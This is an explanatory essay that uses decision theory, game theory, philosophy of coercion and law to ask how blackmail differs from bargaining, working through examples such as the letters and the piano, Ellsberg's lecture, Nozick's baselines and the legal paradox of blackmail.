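# Blackmail, Bargaining and Unfair Demands from a Stronger Opponent

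## What are blackmail and bargaining, and why would anyone need to tell them apart?

Blackmail, in the broad sense, means demanding something under threat of harm. Bargaining is how two parties settle the terms of a deal that could leave both better off. Decision theorists, who study how a rational agent should choose, often favor the rule that an agent should trade but never give in to blackmail. To follow this rule, the agent has to know which of the two it is facing, and it may not be able to tell from the payoffs alone.

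### The letters and the piano

Suppose a man holds some private letters and demands £60 from their author for his silence. If he releases them, the author will lose £100, and the trouble of releasing them will cost him £10. Suppose another man is moving house and offers a neighbour the piano he can't take with him for £60. She would get £100 worth of use from it, and if she doesn't buy it, he will have to pay £10 to have it carted away.

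In pounds, the outcomes look like this, assuming that the man with the letters does what he threatens:

| | Author of the letters | Holder of the letters | Buyer of the piano | Seller of the piano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They agree on £60 | −60 | +60 | +40 | +60 |
| The talks fail | −100 | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Gain from agreeing | 40 | 70 | 40 | 70 |

Economists describe preferences with *utility*, a number that is higher the more an agent prefers an outcome. If an extra pound matters equally to a person however many pounds they have, pounds can stand in for utility. The zero on a utility scale is arbitrary, because only differences in utility affect what the agent chooses. Adding 100 to both of the author's figures therefore changes none of her choices. Her −60 becomes +40 and her −100 becomes 0, which are the buyer's figures. The holder's figures already match the seller's, so once the demand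 has been made and the threat is real, the two cases are the same game.

The *disagreement point* is what each party gets if the talks fail. The *gains from trade* are how much better off the parties are, in total, if they agree, which is £110 in both cases. The author gains £40 by paying the blackmailer, compared with having her letters released. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how threats work, gives a starker example. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each, and Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's money but costs her $500. She demands $1,000 not to press it. Compared with her pressing it, Bob is $9,000 better off if he pays and Alice is $1,500 better off, so she gets about a seventh of the gains from trade. That share makes her seem generous, which is a reason to distrust it as a measure of fairness when one party has made the disagreement point worse on purpose.

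Many prices besides £60 would work. The buyer gains at any price below £100, and the seller gains at any price above minus £10, since he would pay up to £10 to be rid of the piano. All of these deals lie on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of outcomes in which nobody can do better without someone else doing worse, because each pound added to the price moves a pound from the buyer to the seller. Failing to agree lies off the frontier, because there are deals that both would prefer. Both sides want to reach the frontier, but the buyer wants a lower price and the seller a higher one.

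If the holder of the letters keeps quiet for nothing, that outcome is already on the frontier, so his demand adds nothing to the total and only moves £60 from her to him. The sale of the piano, by contrast, turns a joint loss of £10 into a joint gain of £100. This difference depends on counting free silence as what would have happened without the demand.

Game theory's best-known concept, the Nash equilibrium, doesn't pick out a single price. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own. If the seller will take no less than £60 and the buyer will pay no more than £60, they are in equilibrium. The same is true at £20 or £95. The letters case has two kinds of equilibrium. In one, the holder plans to release the letters unless the author pays, and she pays because refusing would cost her £100 instead of £60. In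 the other, she plans to refuse and he plans not to release the letters if she does. Paying would then cost her £60 for no benefit, and releasing the letters would cost him £10 for no benefit.

Much of bargaining is a struggle over which equilibrium the parties end up in. One tactic is *commitment*, which means binding oneself in advance to an act, even one that will leave one worse off when the time comes. The holder might leave the letters with a friend who has orders to publish them unless the money arrives. The author might announce to everyone she knows that she never pays blackmailers, so that paying would damage her credibility as well as cost her £60. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the American policy of refusing ransom to terrorists as an example. A seller can also commit himself, for instance by promising a friend £50 if he sells the piano for less than £90.

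A gentler influence is the *focal point*, an outcome that the parties expect each other to settle on because it stands out. A price of £50 is more likely than £53.70, and if a similar piano sold for £45 last week, £45 may be even more likely. The economist Thomas Schelling made the idea famous with cases where people must coordinate without talking. Filan (2018), in *Insights From the Book 'The Strategy of Conflict'*, highlights Schelling's less familiar point that focal points also matter in bargaining, where the parties can talk freely.

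The simplest model of this is the Ultimatum Game. One player, the Proposer, suggests how to split $10, and the other, the Responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, both get nothing. They play only once. The decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Ultimatum Game*, connects the game to ordinary trade with the example of a used car worth $5,000 to its owner and $8,000 to the only buyer in town. A sale creates $3,000 of value. If the buyer credibly refuses to pay more than $5,300, the owner is in the position of a Responder offered $1 out of $10.

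Most people reject that dollar, though someone who cared only about money would accept it. In the results Yudkowsky quotes, Responders accepted an even split 96% of the time, $4 in 79% of cases, $3 in 45%, $2 in 27% and $1 in 20%. A Proposer who offers $5 to such people can therefore expect to take home $4.80 on average, while one who offers $1 can expect $1.80. People are also much more willing to accept $2 when they know the rules kept the Proposer from offering more. They seem to respond to what the Proposer could have done as well as to the size of their own share.

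Both the letters and the piano fit this model. The pot is £110, and the man making the demand leaves the other side £40, equivalent to about $3.60 out of $10. In this model the blackmailer is a slightly stingy Proposer, no worse than the man with the piano, but most people would say the model leaves out what matters.

### What the word covers

Lawyers often use "blackmail" for something narrower than any demand under threat. The US federal offence, as quoted in Justia's *Blackmail* (2022), is demanding or receiving something valuable under a threat to inform on a violation of federal law, or in return for not informing, and carries up to a year in prison. The legal scholar Berman (2011), in *Blackmail*, classifies threats by whether the threatener is entitled to carry them out. Bargaining is threatening something one may do, which is ordinarily permissible, while extortion is threatening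 something one may not do, which is ordinarily wrong. Berman keeps "blackmail" for the puzzling case in which the act is permissible but the threat is not. The standard example is a threat to disclose an embarrassing secret that one has a right to disclose.

English law defines blackmail more broadly and doesn't require the threat to involve a secret. Under the *Theft Act 1968*, a person commits blackmail by making an "unwarranted demand with menaces" for gain or to cause someone a loss. The demand is unwarranted unless the person making it believes both that there are reasonable grounds for it and that the menaces are a proper means of backing it up.

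Decision theorists use the word "blackmail" more broadly still. In *Semi open thread blackmail* (2013), an online discussion of borderline cases started by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, one participant uses it for every kind of attempted coercion or extortion. This includes kidnapping and a gangster charging a shopkeeper for protection from the gangster's own men. Some readers object that "extortion" already has this meaning, but the broad usage has a historical precedent. In the Scottish Borders, where the word comes from, blackmail was originally what people paid for protection from raiders. The man with the letters is a blackmailer in both the narrow and broad senses, but the rule against giving in concerns blackmail in the broad sense.

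None of these definitions covers every threat. In an economic analysis of threats, Shavell considers blackmail, extortion and robbery alongside threats that nobody thinks of banning, such as a customer's threat to go elsewhere unless the price comes down.

### Why an agent needs the distinction

An agent that ignores the distinction pays whenever paying is cheaper than the harm. If it had written the letters, it would pay £60 to avoid losing £100. But other people have letters too, or can get some. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, the main difference between the two kinds of deal is that giving in to a threat encourages other people to make threats, while a successful trade encourages other people to trade. If the payment attracts just one more demand of the same size, and the agent pays that as well, it has lost £120, which is more than the £100 it would have lost by letting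 the first man release the letters.

An agent that refused every demand backed by an "or else" could protect itself from blackmail, but it couldn't buy a piano, because every asking price comes with an implied threat not to sell. Armstrong, in *Extortion and trade negotiations*, describes ordinary trade talks as repeated threats, with each side implying that it will walk away if the other turns down its latest offer. An agent that refused them all would miss out on a £40 gain from the piano, and on similar gains from everything else it might have bought.

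People who are visibly willing to give in can also invite demands in ordinary bargaining. If a seller can see that a buyer will pay anything under £100 for a piano, he will charge her £99. She is worse off for showing how much she would pay, even though nobody has threatened to hurt her. This is one reason to suspect that blackmail and hard bargaining differ only in degree.

The rule against giving in also depends on whether one thinks an agent chooses acts or policies. On causal decision theory, the standard academic view, the agent compares the consequences of the acts now open to it. Once the holder of the letters has committed himself to releasing them if the author refuses, she loses £100 by refusing and £60 by paying, so she should pay. On *updateless decision theory*, she should follow the policy that would have been best to adopt in advance, taking into account how others respond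 to their predictions of it. If the holder can foresee that she will refuse, he has nothing to gain from a demand and would lose £10 by carrying out the threat, so he makes no demand and she loses nothing.

The second way of choosing carries a risk, because some blackmailers predict badly and some don't care whether she will pay. Suppose an author known to pay will certainly face the demand, and an author known to refuse will have her letters released anyway with probability *q*. The first expects to lose £60 and the second £100 × *q*, so refusing is better if *q* is below 0.6.

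Philosophers can agree that the author who refuses is likely to keep more of her money, but they disagree about whether refusing is rational. Wolfgang Schwarz, a critic of Yudkowsky's work on decision theory, writes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that on the standard view an agent is sometimes better off being irrational, and that blackmail is a stock example. On that view, the author is irrational but lucky to have a temperament that makes her refuse. Yudkowsky's side holds that she is rational.

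Thinking in policies doesn't remove the need to tell blackmail from trade. The buyer of the piano could adopt a policy of refusing to pay more than £1. This would work against a seller who foresaw it and looked only at the consequences of his next act. Yudkowsky argues that a Responder who predictably rejects anything under $9 will get $9 from such a Proposer. But if the seller has a policy of accepting nothing under £99, the piano goes to the tip. The reasons for standing firm against a blackmailer are also reasons for standing firm against the seller, so the buyer needs some other way to decide when to stop.

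### From Ellsberg to Nesov

Daniel Ellsberg did not need to separate blackmail from bargaining, because he treated blackmail as one part of bargaining and asked how it works. In March 1959 Ellsberg, then a young economist at Harvard, gave a lecture in Boston that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, later published as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968). It describes a game in which a victim can comply or resist and a threatener can accept the result or punish. For Ellsberg, influencing someone's choice by threats is coercion, whether people call it blackmail or deterrence. The threatener's practical problem is to make the victim believe in a punishment that would also hurt the threatener. The lecture was one of six, and Ellsberg insisted in a letter to the Harvard *Crimson* that the whole series was an abstract analysis of "the role of threats in bargaining".

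The distinction between blackmail and bargaining began to matter when people tried to specify agents that would refuse blackmail on principle, since such an agent needs to be told what to refuse. Vladimir Nesov's *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* raised the problem in December 2010 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality. Nesov accepted "don't respond to blackmail" as a reasonable heuristic, but asked whether "blackmail" was a fundamental concept of decision theory or just a label, like "rude", for situations that provoke a certain kind of disapproval. If it was just a label, applying the rule would depend mostly on intuition. Nesov leaned towards this second answer, because the most obvious way of drawing the line, a comparison with what would have happened by default, seemed inadequate.

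## Can a threat be told from an offer by comparing it with a default outcome?

The *default*, which philosophers call the baseline, is what would have happened if nobody had made a demand or an offer. It seems to separate the letters from the piano. If the man with the letters had never approached their author, she would have kept both her £60 and her privacy, so his approach leaves her worse off. If the man with the piano had never approached his neighbour, she would have kept her £60 and gone without a piano, so his approach leaves her no worse off. But by the time either woman has to choose, the approach has already happened, and people who agree about everything else can disagree about what would have happened without it.

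### The same game with a different starting point

Adding 100 to the author's figures turned the letters into the piano. The match extends to a third outcome, because each man may be bluffing. The holder might hear the author refuse and keep quiet anyway, which costs neither of them anything. The seller might hear his neighbour refuse and then give her the piano, which is worth £100 to her and saves him the £10 for carting it away. With the 100 added, the figures are:

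| | Author of the letters (100 added) | Holder of the letters | Buyer of the piano | Seller of the piano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She pays £60 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| She refuses, and he releases the letters or carts the piano away | 0 | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| She refuses, and he keeps quiet or gives her the piano | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The two cases still match when the result of refusing is uncertain. If the author thinks there is a 70% chance that the holder will release the letters, she expects to lose £70 by refusing and £60 by paying, so paying is better by £10. If the buyer thinks there is a 70% chance that the piano will go to the tip and a 30% chance of getting it free, he expects to gain £30 by refusing and £40 by paying, so paying is again better by £10.

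The two cases differ only in what would have happened if the man had said nothing. The outcome would have been the bottom row for the letters and the middle row for the piano. An agent that knows only the payoffs and probabilities can't work out which row is the default.

The wording of a proposal doesn't show whether it is a threat or an offer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* points out that threats and ordinary offers both have the form "I will bring about this consequence if and only if you do that". "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug.

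Nesov's definition of blackmail includes the default outcome. The blackmailer's decision leaves the victim with two options, both worse for her than the default, and one of them is better for the blackmailer. In ordinary bargaining, the default is worse for the person receiving the offer than the options she now has. The author's options, −60 and −100, are both below her default of 0. The buyer's options are +40 and 0, and her default is also 0. The definition of bargaining therefore has to allow for ties, since a buyer who turns down a sale usually returns to her default.

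The definition also needs to be changed to handle mixed proposals. Suppose the man with the letters demands £60 but also offers a piano. The author would now be £40 better off than the default if she paid, so her options are no longer both worse than the default, yet the threat to release the letters is the same as before. Philosophers call such proposals "throffers", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes them as threats. By its test, a proposal is a threat if the consequence that the recipient likes less, here the result of refusing, leaves her worse off than the default.

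Nesov's objection applies to both versions. Once someone has made a demand, the default outcome can no longer happen, so it is unclear why it should matter. An agent that considers only what can still happen sees no difference between someone who refrains from harming it and someone who does it good. In Nesov's example, such an agent would regard a stranger's not blowing up its car as a charitable gift.

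One answer is that making the demand was itself a move in the game, so an analysis that starts after the demand leaves out the first move. This will not persuade a causal decision theorist, because the demand has already been made and no one can now influence it. Someone who chooses policies has more reason to care, since a policy of refusing may affect whether the demand is made at all.

### Armstrong's extortion tree

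Armstrong's diagram of extortion includes the first turn, in which a blackmailer, B, either lets the default happen or makes a threat. If B threatens, the victim, V, surrenders or resists. If V resists, B carries out the threat or doesn't. Armstrong calls this extortion if certain outcomes are better or worse than others. Both the letters and the piano can be checked against these conditions.

| What extortion requires | Letters | Piano |
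|---|---|---|
| Surrender is B's best outcome | Yes: 60 against 0 or −10 | Yes: 60 against 0 or −10 |
| Surrender is worse for V than the default | Yes: −60 against 0 | No: 40 against 0 |
| Carrying out the threat is worse for B than not doing so | Yes: −10 against 0 | Yes: −10 against 0 |
| Carrying out the threat is worse for B than the default | Yes: −10 against 0 | No: −10 either way |
| Carrying out the threat is worse for V than the default | Yes: −100 against 0 | No: 0 either way |

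If surrender weren't B's best outcome, B would have no reason to make the threat. The comparisons with V's surrender and B's costs ensure that it is a true threat. Armstrong adds the comparison between V's punishment and V's default to separate extortion from ordinary haggling, in which both sides threaten to walk away.

The demand counts as a threat because B would lose by carrying it out. A holder who would enjoy seeing the letters in print would release them by default. The author's default would then be −£100, and his demand for £60 would be an offer that saves her £40.

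Armstrong's last requirement adds less than it seems to. V has a reason to surrender only if the punishment would be worse for her than surrendering. If surrendering is also worse than the default, the punishment must be worse than the default too. So for any threat that could persuade V, we only need to check whether surrendering would leave her worse off than the default would.

Whether a demand is a threat or an offer depends on the default outcome. Suppose the seller had promised his neighbour the piano for nothing, then asks her for £60 on the day of the move. Her default is a free piano, worth £100 to her, and his is £0, because he would have had no cartage to pay. If she pays, she gets £40, which is less than her default. If he carts the piano away, she gets nothing and he loses £10. This meets every requirement for extortion, although the figures in the table of outcomes have not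 changed.

Armstrong warns that the tree has nothing to do with fairness, since people can extort fair treatment. Many boycotts by the American civil rights movement would count as extortion if the default was that businesses kept both their customers and their segregated counters. People who admire the boycotts can accept the label, or they can argue that the businesses were never entitled to that default. The second response uses a moral standard to choose the default.

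### What is normal and what is right

Philosophers' modern discussion of defaults goes back to Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". According to *Coercion* (2026), a set of course notes on the essay, Nozick proposed that a threat makes the consequences of an act worse than they would be in the normal course of events, and an offer makes them better. His full phrase was the "normal or natural or expected course of events", and "expected" can mean either what people predict or what they think others owe them.

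Nozick saw that a proposal can be an offer compared with what usually happens but a threat compared with what morality requires. In an example that Kiener, in *Coercion*, calls canonical, a slave owner beats a slave every morning for reasons unconnected with the slave's behaviour. One day the owner says that there will be no beating tomorrow if, and only if, the slave performs a certain act. This is an offer if the default is what usually happens, because the slave can now escape a beating that was otherwise certain, but it is a threat if the default is what morality requires, because nobody should beat or own the slave.

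Nozick's solution was to take as the default whichever course of events the recipient prefers, the usual one or the morally required one. The slave prefers the morally required one, so the proposal is a threat. *Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman 1981) discusses another of Nozick's cases, in which a dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 announces that from now on the addict must also do something disagreeable. Suppose morality requires the dealer to supply no drugs. The addict prefers the usual arrangement, so that is the default, and the new terms are a threat.

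Nozick's tie-breaker gives the answers that most people want in both cases, but it is hard to limit to cases where the two standards disagree. The philosopher Michael Gorr argued that if the recipient's preferences matter in those cases, they should also matter when the standards agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that customers would like free electricity, so on Gorr's proposal a company that cuts off people who don't pay their bills would be coercing them. An agent that uses the tie-breaker to decide what to refuse faces the same problem. The buyer of the piano would prefer to get it for free, so she needs something other than her preferences to rule out a free piano as the default.

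One could always use the moral standard to set the default. Zimmerman objects that we would then have to settle what justice requires before we could say who is coercing whom. Socialists and defenders of capitalism have long argued over whether wage labour is coercive because both sides thought the answer would help to show whether capitalism was just, and under the moral standard it couldn't. Zimmerman also borrows a counterexample from the philosopher Daniel Lyons. A donor who has supported a college for years threatens to stop unless it admits more women. The donor has no duty to give, so the moral standard doesn't count this as a coercive threat. Yet it still seems to be one, even though the demand may be just, and it does count as one if the default is what usually happens.

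What usually happens is also a poor baseline. A butcher who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than they were last week, and on Nozick's account that makes the new price a threat. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought this was plainly wrong, since the butcher has only made a less attractive offer. According to *Coercion* (2026), the course notes on Frankfurt's 1973 essay, the remedy is to compare the proposal with a *subtraction baseline*, which is what would have happened if the proposer had never intervened. Without the butcher, his customers would have no meat from him at any price, so even the higher price is an offer.

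The difficulty then is deciding how much to subtract. The slave owner's latest proposal is an offer if we subtract only the proposal, because the beatings would go on, but a threat if we subtract the slave owner, because they would stop. Someone who steals a painting and proposes to sell it back has made an offer if we subtract only the proposal, but not if we also subtract the theft. In the case of the letters, the result is the same either way, because the author would have kept her privacy with or without the man. But that case was clearly a threat even without the test.

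The drug dealer's new terms also count as an offer under the subtraction test, since the addict would have no drugs without the dealer. Frankfurt wanted to allow that withholding a benefit could sometimes be a threat, so he added a second test. A proposal is also a threat if the proposer has the recipient in his power and demands an improper price. The recipient is in his power if he badly needs the benefit and can't readily get it elsewhere. By this test, a butcher who exploited a starving customer would also be making a threat, but applying it requires already knowing which prices are improper.

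Zimmerman's default outcome leaves out whatever the proposer is doing to keep the recipient from a better alternative. Suppose an employer offers a destitute person on an island just enough pay to live on. The job is better than starving, so it looks like an offer. But if the employer has been stopping the islanders from building boats, the job should be compared with what this person could have earned on the mainland, which makes it coercive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the obstruction may be what coerces the person in this case, and that the job offer may only be how the employer profits from it.

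### The drowning swimmer

Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987) compares several ways of fixing the default. *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), a set of course notes on the book, gives a case in which A offers to rescue B, who is drowning, for $10,000. On a *statistical test*, the default is what would predictably happen to B if A did nothing. B would drown, so A is making an offer. On a *moral test*, the default is what A ought to do. If A has a duty to save B for nothing, A is making a threat, because unless B pays, B will be worse off than B has a right to be. A *phenomenological test* asks how the proposal looks to B, who might see it as a godsend or a hold-up.

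The outcomes follow the same pattern as in the letters and piano examples. B can pay and live, refuse and drown, or refuse and find that A was bluffing. The default is drowning under the statistical test and a free rescue under the moral test. Nozick had used a drowning man to make a similar point about custom, arguing that asking for money is a threat where people normally rescue one another and an offer where they normally let one another drown.

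Wertheimer thought that claims about coercion serve different purposes and need different facts to support them. The facts that make a confession invalid may not be enough to excuse someone from responsibility for a crime. For legal purposes, Wertheimer favoured the moral test, usually put in terms of rights, but also required that the victim have no reasonable choice but to give in. Threatening to trample someone's flowers is wrong, but it wouldn't excuse them for giving in and killing someone, because they could reasonably refuse.

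B is in the water and must decide whether to pay. If the moral test is right, A is extorting money, and an agent that refuses all extortion should refuse to pay. That agent will drown if A is callous enough to leave it in the water. The moral test may therefore be a bad way for B to decide how to answer A, even if it is a good way to decide whether A deserves blame or whether B can get the $10,000 back in court.

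The moral test works less well for blackmail in the lawyers' narrow sense. If the holder is entitled to release the letters, the author has no right to his silence. Releasing them wouldn't leave her worse off than she has a right to be, so by that test he is making her an offer. According to Kiener, some philosophers who favour a moral account add that a proposal is also illegitimate if it ties a permissible act to a demand in an improper way, as when someone threatens to report a person's crimes unless that person enrols in a medical trial. This addition rules out the blackmailer's proposal, but the verdict now depends on what counts as "improper" rather than on a comparison with the default.

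Anderson (2008), in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, blames the search for a baseline on a habit of looking only at the victim. A bookseller who asks a high price for a first edition of *On Liberty* is in a sense making a demand and threatening to keep the book. A theory concerned only with how the proposal changes the customer's incentives needs a baseline to tell the bookseller from an armed robber. Anderson would instead look at the robber, who has taken the trouble to get and carry a gun and can do damage that others can't easily prevent. This works well for robbers but helps less with the letters, because the holder's power over the author comes from having something she cares about, much as the bookseller's power over a customer does.

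### Disputed defaults

In *Duller blackmail definitions*, Armstrong (2013) compared two things a government might tell a shopkeeper. One is that the police guard taxpayers against criminals. The other is that the police don't wreck the shops of people who pay their taxes. Under both, the shop survives if the owner pays and probably doesn't if the owner refuses. In Armstrong's view, the two statements therefore describe the same futures and differ only in which outcome counts as the default.

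Richard Kennaway, a participant in the same online discussion, replied that the starting point is the state of things before the negotiation, and that everyone involved knows what that was. A blackmailer removes that state as an option, while a shopkeeper adds an option and leaves the old ones in place. Armstrong answered that people rarely agree on the starting point, especially if they have dealt with each other for a long time and things have changed along the way.

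Nesov raised a deeper problem: the default has to be a forecast of everything that is going to happen, including what other people are disposed to do. Suppose that when negotiations begin, a landslide is already heading for your uninsured country house. The house is still standing, but the default outcome is that it will be destroyed. If the man you are negotiating with is by nature inclined to smash shops, his disposition is as much a part of your situation as the landslide. Anyone who wants to include the landslide in the default but exclude the man's disposition has to justify treating them differently.

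Kennaway's answers to other cases suggest that facts alone weren't enough to identify the default. In one, a seller has agreed to supply a car for £100, which both sides presume will be black, and then asks for more. Armstrong asked whether the default was a black car, a green car or just a car. Kennaway replied that it was the existing agreement, including the reasonable presumption about the colour. That may be right, but it relies on what the buyer was entitled to rather than on the situation before the negotiation, when the seller hadn't delivered any car.

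In real disputes, each side may sincerely believe in its own default. Armstrong's first example is the Cuban missile crisis. The Americans assumed there would be no nuclear missiles in Cuba, so they saw the Soviet Union as recklessly breaking the peace. The Soviets assumed a country could station missiles on an ally's territory, as the Americans had in Turkey. Once the blockade was in place and Soviet ships were on their way, the default looked like nuclear war, and almost no demand could count as extortion compared with that.

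The same disagreement can arise in a pay dispute, where nobody's life is at stake. The union says that the company has always paid decently, so a cut is an attack on the workers. Management says that the default is a profitable company, and that in a declining industry pay declines too. If one side asks for more after weeks of talks have produced the outline of a deal, it is unclear whether to compare the request with the old wages, the falling profits or the unsigned deal. Professional negotiators know that the default can change, and they try to change it. They say that their army may be hard to control once it arrives, or that their president is crazy and needs to be given something. This lets them present a threat as a request for help with a disaster that was coming anyway.

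Armstrong's example of a photographer shows that intentions can't always distinguish a threat from an offer. A photographer who takes pictures of an adulterous couple and sells them to the couple for a lot of money is a blackmailer. But if the couple merely wandered into a picture of something else, he might say he is charging for the loss of a good photograph. He might like to work in places where couples meet in secret because the extra income is welcome. Or he might have no such thought, but photographers who work elsewhere can't make a living and have left the trade. In this last version, nobody planned to extort money, yet the couples pay as much as if somebody had.

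In another of Armstrong's examples, one person has all the food and another has all the water. One possible default is that the talks fail and both die. But both know that they will trade something, and it is odd to compare a deal with an outcome that neither would ever allow. If the default is instead a trade just large enough to keep them both alive, it already includes part of the bargain being judged.

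Some people have tried to define the default from the game itself, without considering what anyone expects or deserves. One participant in the online debate over Nesov's question proposed stretching the time between moves towards infinity, so that each player gives almost no weight to what comes later. In the limit, players care only about the present, so threats and promises don't affect them. The proposal takes the way they would act as the default.

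This gives the right result for the letters. Releasing them costs £10 now, and a man who cares only about the present gains nothing by it, so the default is silence. It gives the wrong result for the piano. Carting the piano away costs £10 now and giving it to the neighbour costs nothing, so a seller who ignored future payments would give it away. That makes the free piano the default and his request for £60 a threat. Nesov had tentatively suggested that the default might be the course on which the other party spends the least to influence someone. A simple version of that idea, in which the default is whatever takes the least effort, also fails for the piano. Both methods work better for a seller who would happily keep what he is selling. Neither works for the slave, because the owner may enjoy the beatings and would continue them even if there were no future.

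Armstrong concluded that people build defaults from norms, most of them unwritten. This is why extortion is easiest to recognise when it also breaks a rule or betrays trust. He added that having an agreed default matters more than having exactly the right one, because people can adjust to it once they know it. This is good advice for designing laws or contracts, but it is little help to someone whose opponent insists on a different default.

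### Property as coercion

Long before Nozick, Hale (1923) argued in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* that an economy of private property and free contract, which its defenders thought almost free of coercion, was full of it. By default, the law forbids anyone to use an owner's property without the owner's consent. The owner can lift this prohibition and can charge for doing so. Someone who pays five cents for a bag of peanuts is buying relief from a legal duty not to eat them.

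Hale applied the same reasoning to work. A person without property has to eat, and the law forbids him to eat food that belongs to someone else. He can't grow his own, because the land has owners, or make goods to sell, because the machines have owners. He can get food only by obeying an employer, so the law of property drives him to the factory. Workers can also put pressure on employers by threatening to leave. Whatever they get above bare subsistence, apart from what an employer gives out of generosity or moral obligation, is the price the employer pays to keep them. For Hale, a person's income depends on how much coercive power that person has, for both attack and defence.

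A person can make a threat by proposing to do nothing, so we can't distinguish an owner who refuses to sell from a blackmailer just by saying that the owner fails to help while the blackmailer does harm. Hale gave the example of a motorist who tells a pedestrian that he will take care to stop his car when they meet on the road only if she pays him a thousand dollars. The motorist is charging for a positive act, braking, and threatening only to leave it undone. Everybody would still call this a threat, and Hale thought this was because drivers have a duty to brake.

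Hale argued against defining coercion as demanding payment for doing one's duty. If this means legal duty, every legal system forbids private coercion by definition, so there is no point asking whether a particular system does. If it means moral duty, the reasoning is circular, because people condemn a form of pressure as coercive when they only called it coercive because they had already condemned it. Hale also considered whether a threat is an act planned solely to extract payment, but thought that this distinction too rested on a moral judgment. Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, has since built a legal test on a related idea. The test depends on whether the threatened act would have happened if no threat had been possible, which is a different counterfactual from the default.

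Hale insisted that calling an act coercive did not condemn it. The default in the argument is roughly what people could do if the law didn't stop them. Without property law, the neighbour could walk in and take the piano, so her default would be a free piano, just as the author's default is free silence. The payoffs and the default are then the same in both cases, so the seller and the blackmailer are once again doing the same thing.

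The philosopher Matt Zwolinski replies to Hale in *Are markets coercive?* (2026), published in *Politics, Philosophy & Economics*. He agrees with Hale that defenders of the market beg the question when they define coercion as a violation of rights and then find no coercion in voluntary exchange. But he objects that Hale's argument applies to any legally protected right to exclude others, including a person's right to exclude others from their own body. In a post announcing the article, also titled *Are Markets Coercive?*, he gives the example of someone who refuses to donate a kidney. By Hale's logic, this person is coercing the patient who will die without it.

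Zwolinski calls the underlying problem "baseline nihilism". Every set of rules leaves some people with fewer options than they would have under another set. If that is enough for coercion, then changing the rules only moves coercion from one group to another, and there is as much of it in Sweden as in North Korea. Hale accepted that moving an owner's control to public officials would leave the amount of constraint unchanged. A follower of Hale could add that "coercion" is a descriptive word and need not distinguish good societies from bad ones. But Hale's modern admirers use the word to attack particular arrangements, and they can't do that if it applies equally to all of them. An agent that wants to trade but refuse blackmail has the same problem, because if its baseline makes every price a threat, it has to refuse everything or nothing.

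Zwolinski instead counts every restriction of one person's options by another's institutionally backed power as coercion, then judges how much each case matters by how important the lost options are, what alternatives remain and how directly one person controls another. By all of these measures, a worker in a company town with one employer, dangerous conditions and barely enough pay to live on suffers serious coercion. The coercion is slight for a worker who can choose among many decent employers and fall back on unemployment insurance. This approach distinguishes cases that Hale's definition groups together, and it is a sensible way to decide which workers most need help. But the worker in the company town is also the one least able to refuse the job, so the seriousness of the coercion is not a reason to refuse it.

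## Why does the law punish blackmail when its parts are legal?

Suppose the man with the letters got them honestly and can legally publish them. He can also legally ask people for money. But if he asks the author for £60 in return for not publishing, he risks prison in England, and every American state has a law against it. The author may even be glad to pay, since publication would cost her £100. Legal scholars call this the paradox of blackmail. To explain it, they have proposed many ways to distinguish blackmail from an ordinary sale, several of which don't depend on a default outcome.

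### Lawful acts and unlawful threats

In Berman's scheme, blackmail is an exception to the rule that a threat has the same status as the act threatened. There are exceptions in the other direction too. Many people think a country may threaten nuclear retaliation to deter an attack, even if carrying out the threat would be wrong.

The law does not strictly contradict itself by punishing blackmail. Gordon (1993), in *Truth and Consequences*, argues that it would only if people always had a right to threaten what they have a right to do, and they don't. The law also forbids people to sell some of their freedoms, such as their vote. Hardin, in *Blackmailing for Mutual Good*, adds that it can be legal to buy a gun and to fire it, but not to kill someone with it. Lawful acts can therefore add up to a crime, but this doesn't explain why the acts that make up blackmail do.

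Berman thinks there are two puzzles. Suppose an acquaintance demands $10,000 from a gay man for not telling his colleagues about his sexuality. Telling them would be legal, but most people would think it wrong, so the acquaintance is threatening to do something wrong. The only puzzle is why the law punishes the threat and not the disclosure, and the value of free speech or the difficulty of policing gossip might explain that. Now suppose the acquaintance demands $10,000 from a husband for not telling his wife about his affair. This case is much harder to explain, because many people think the demand is wrong even though they think it would be morally permissible to tell her.

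### Paying to bury information

Economists have a further reason to be puzzled, because they usually favour voluntary exchanges and blackmail looks like one. Douglas Ginsburg and Paul Shechtman argued that blackmail wastes resources. In their example, a blackmailer spends $200 on research to find a secret that the victim will pay $300 to suppress. The $300 only changes hands, but the $200 is wasted on uncovering information that is then kept secret. The economist Ronald Coase endorsed the argument.

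The argument that banning blackmail prevents wasted effort works badly for secrets discovered by accident. If a man found the letters in a second-hand desk, he did no research, so forbidding his demand prevents no waste. Ginsburg and Shechtman replied that publishing the letters would still take some effort, and that his only reason to do so would be to show future victims that he carries out his threats. Berman answers that posting a letter costs almost nothing, that the man might publish out of spite, and that a reputation for carrying out threats, even when doing so hurts him, is useful in any negotiation. In lawful business, such a reputation can win someone a larger share of the gains from trade, so if building one is wasteful, much ordinary hard bargaining is too.

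Making blackmail a crime may also be a poor way to prevent the waste. The legal scholar Joseph Isenbergh argued that if courts merely refused to enforce agreements to keep quiet, a victim couldn't rely on the blackmailer's promise and wouldn't pay much for it. When blackmail is a crime, the victim can report a blackmailer who breaks his promise, which makes his silence more reliable and lets him charge more for it. Few cases reach the courts, and the judge Richard Posner took this as a sign that the law deters people. But Berman suspects that blackmail is common and that most victims pay, since a sensible blackmailer will ask for little enough that the victim would rather pay than go to the police.

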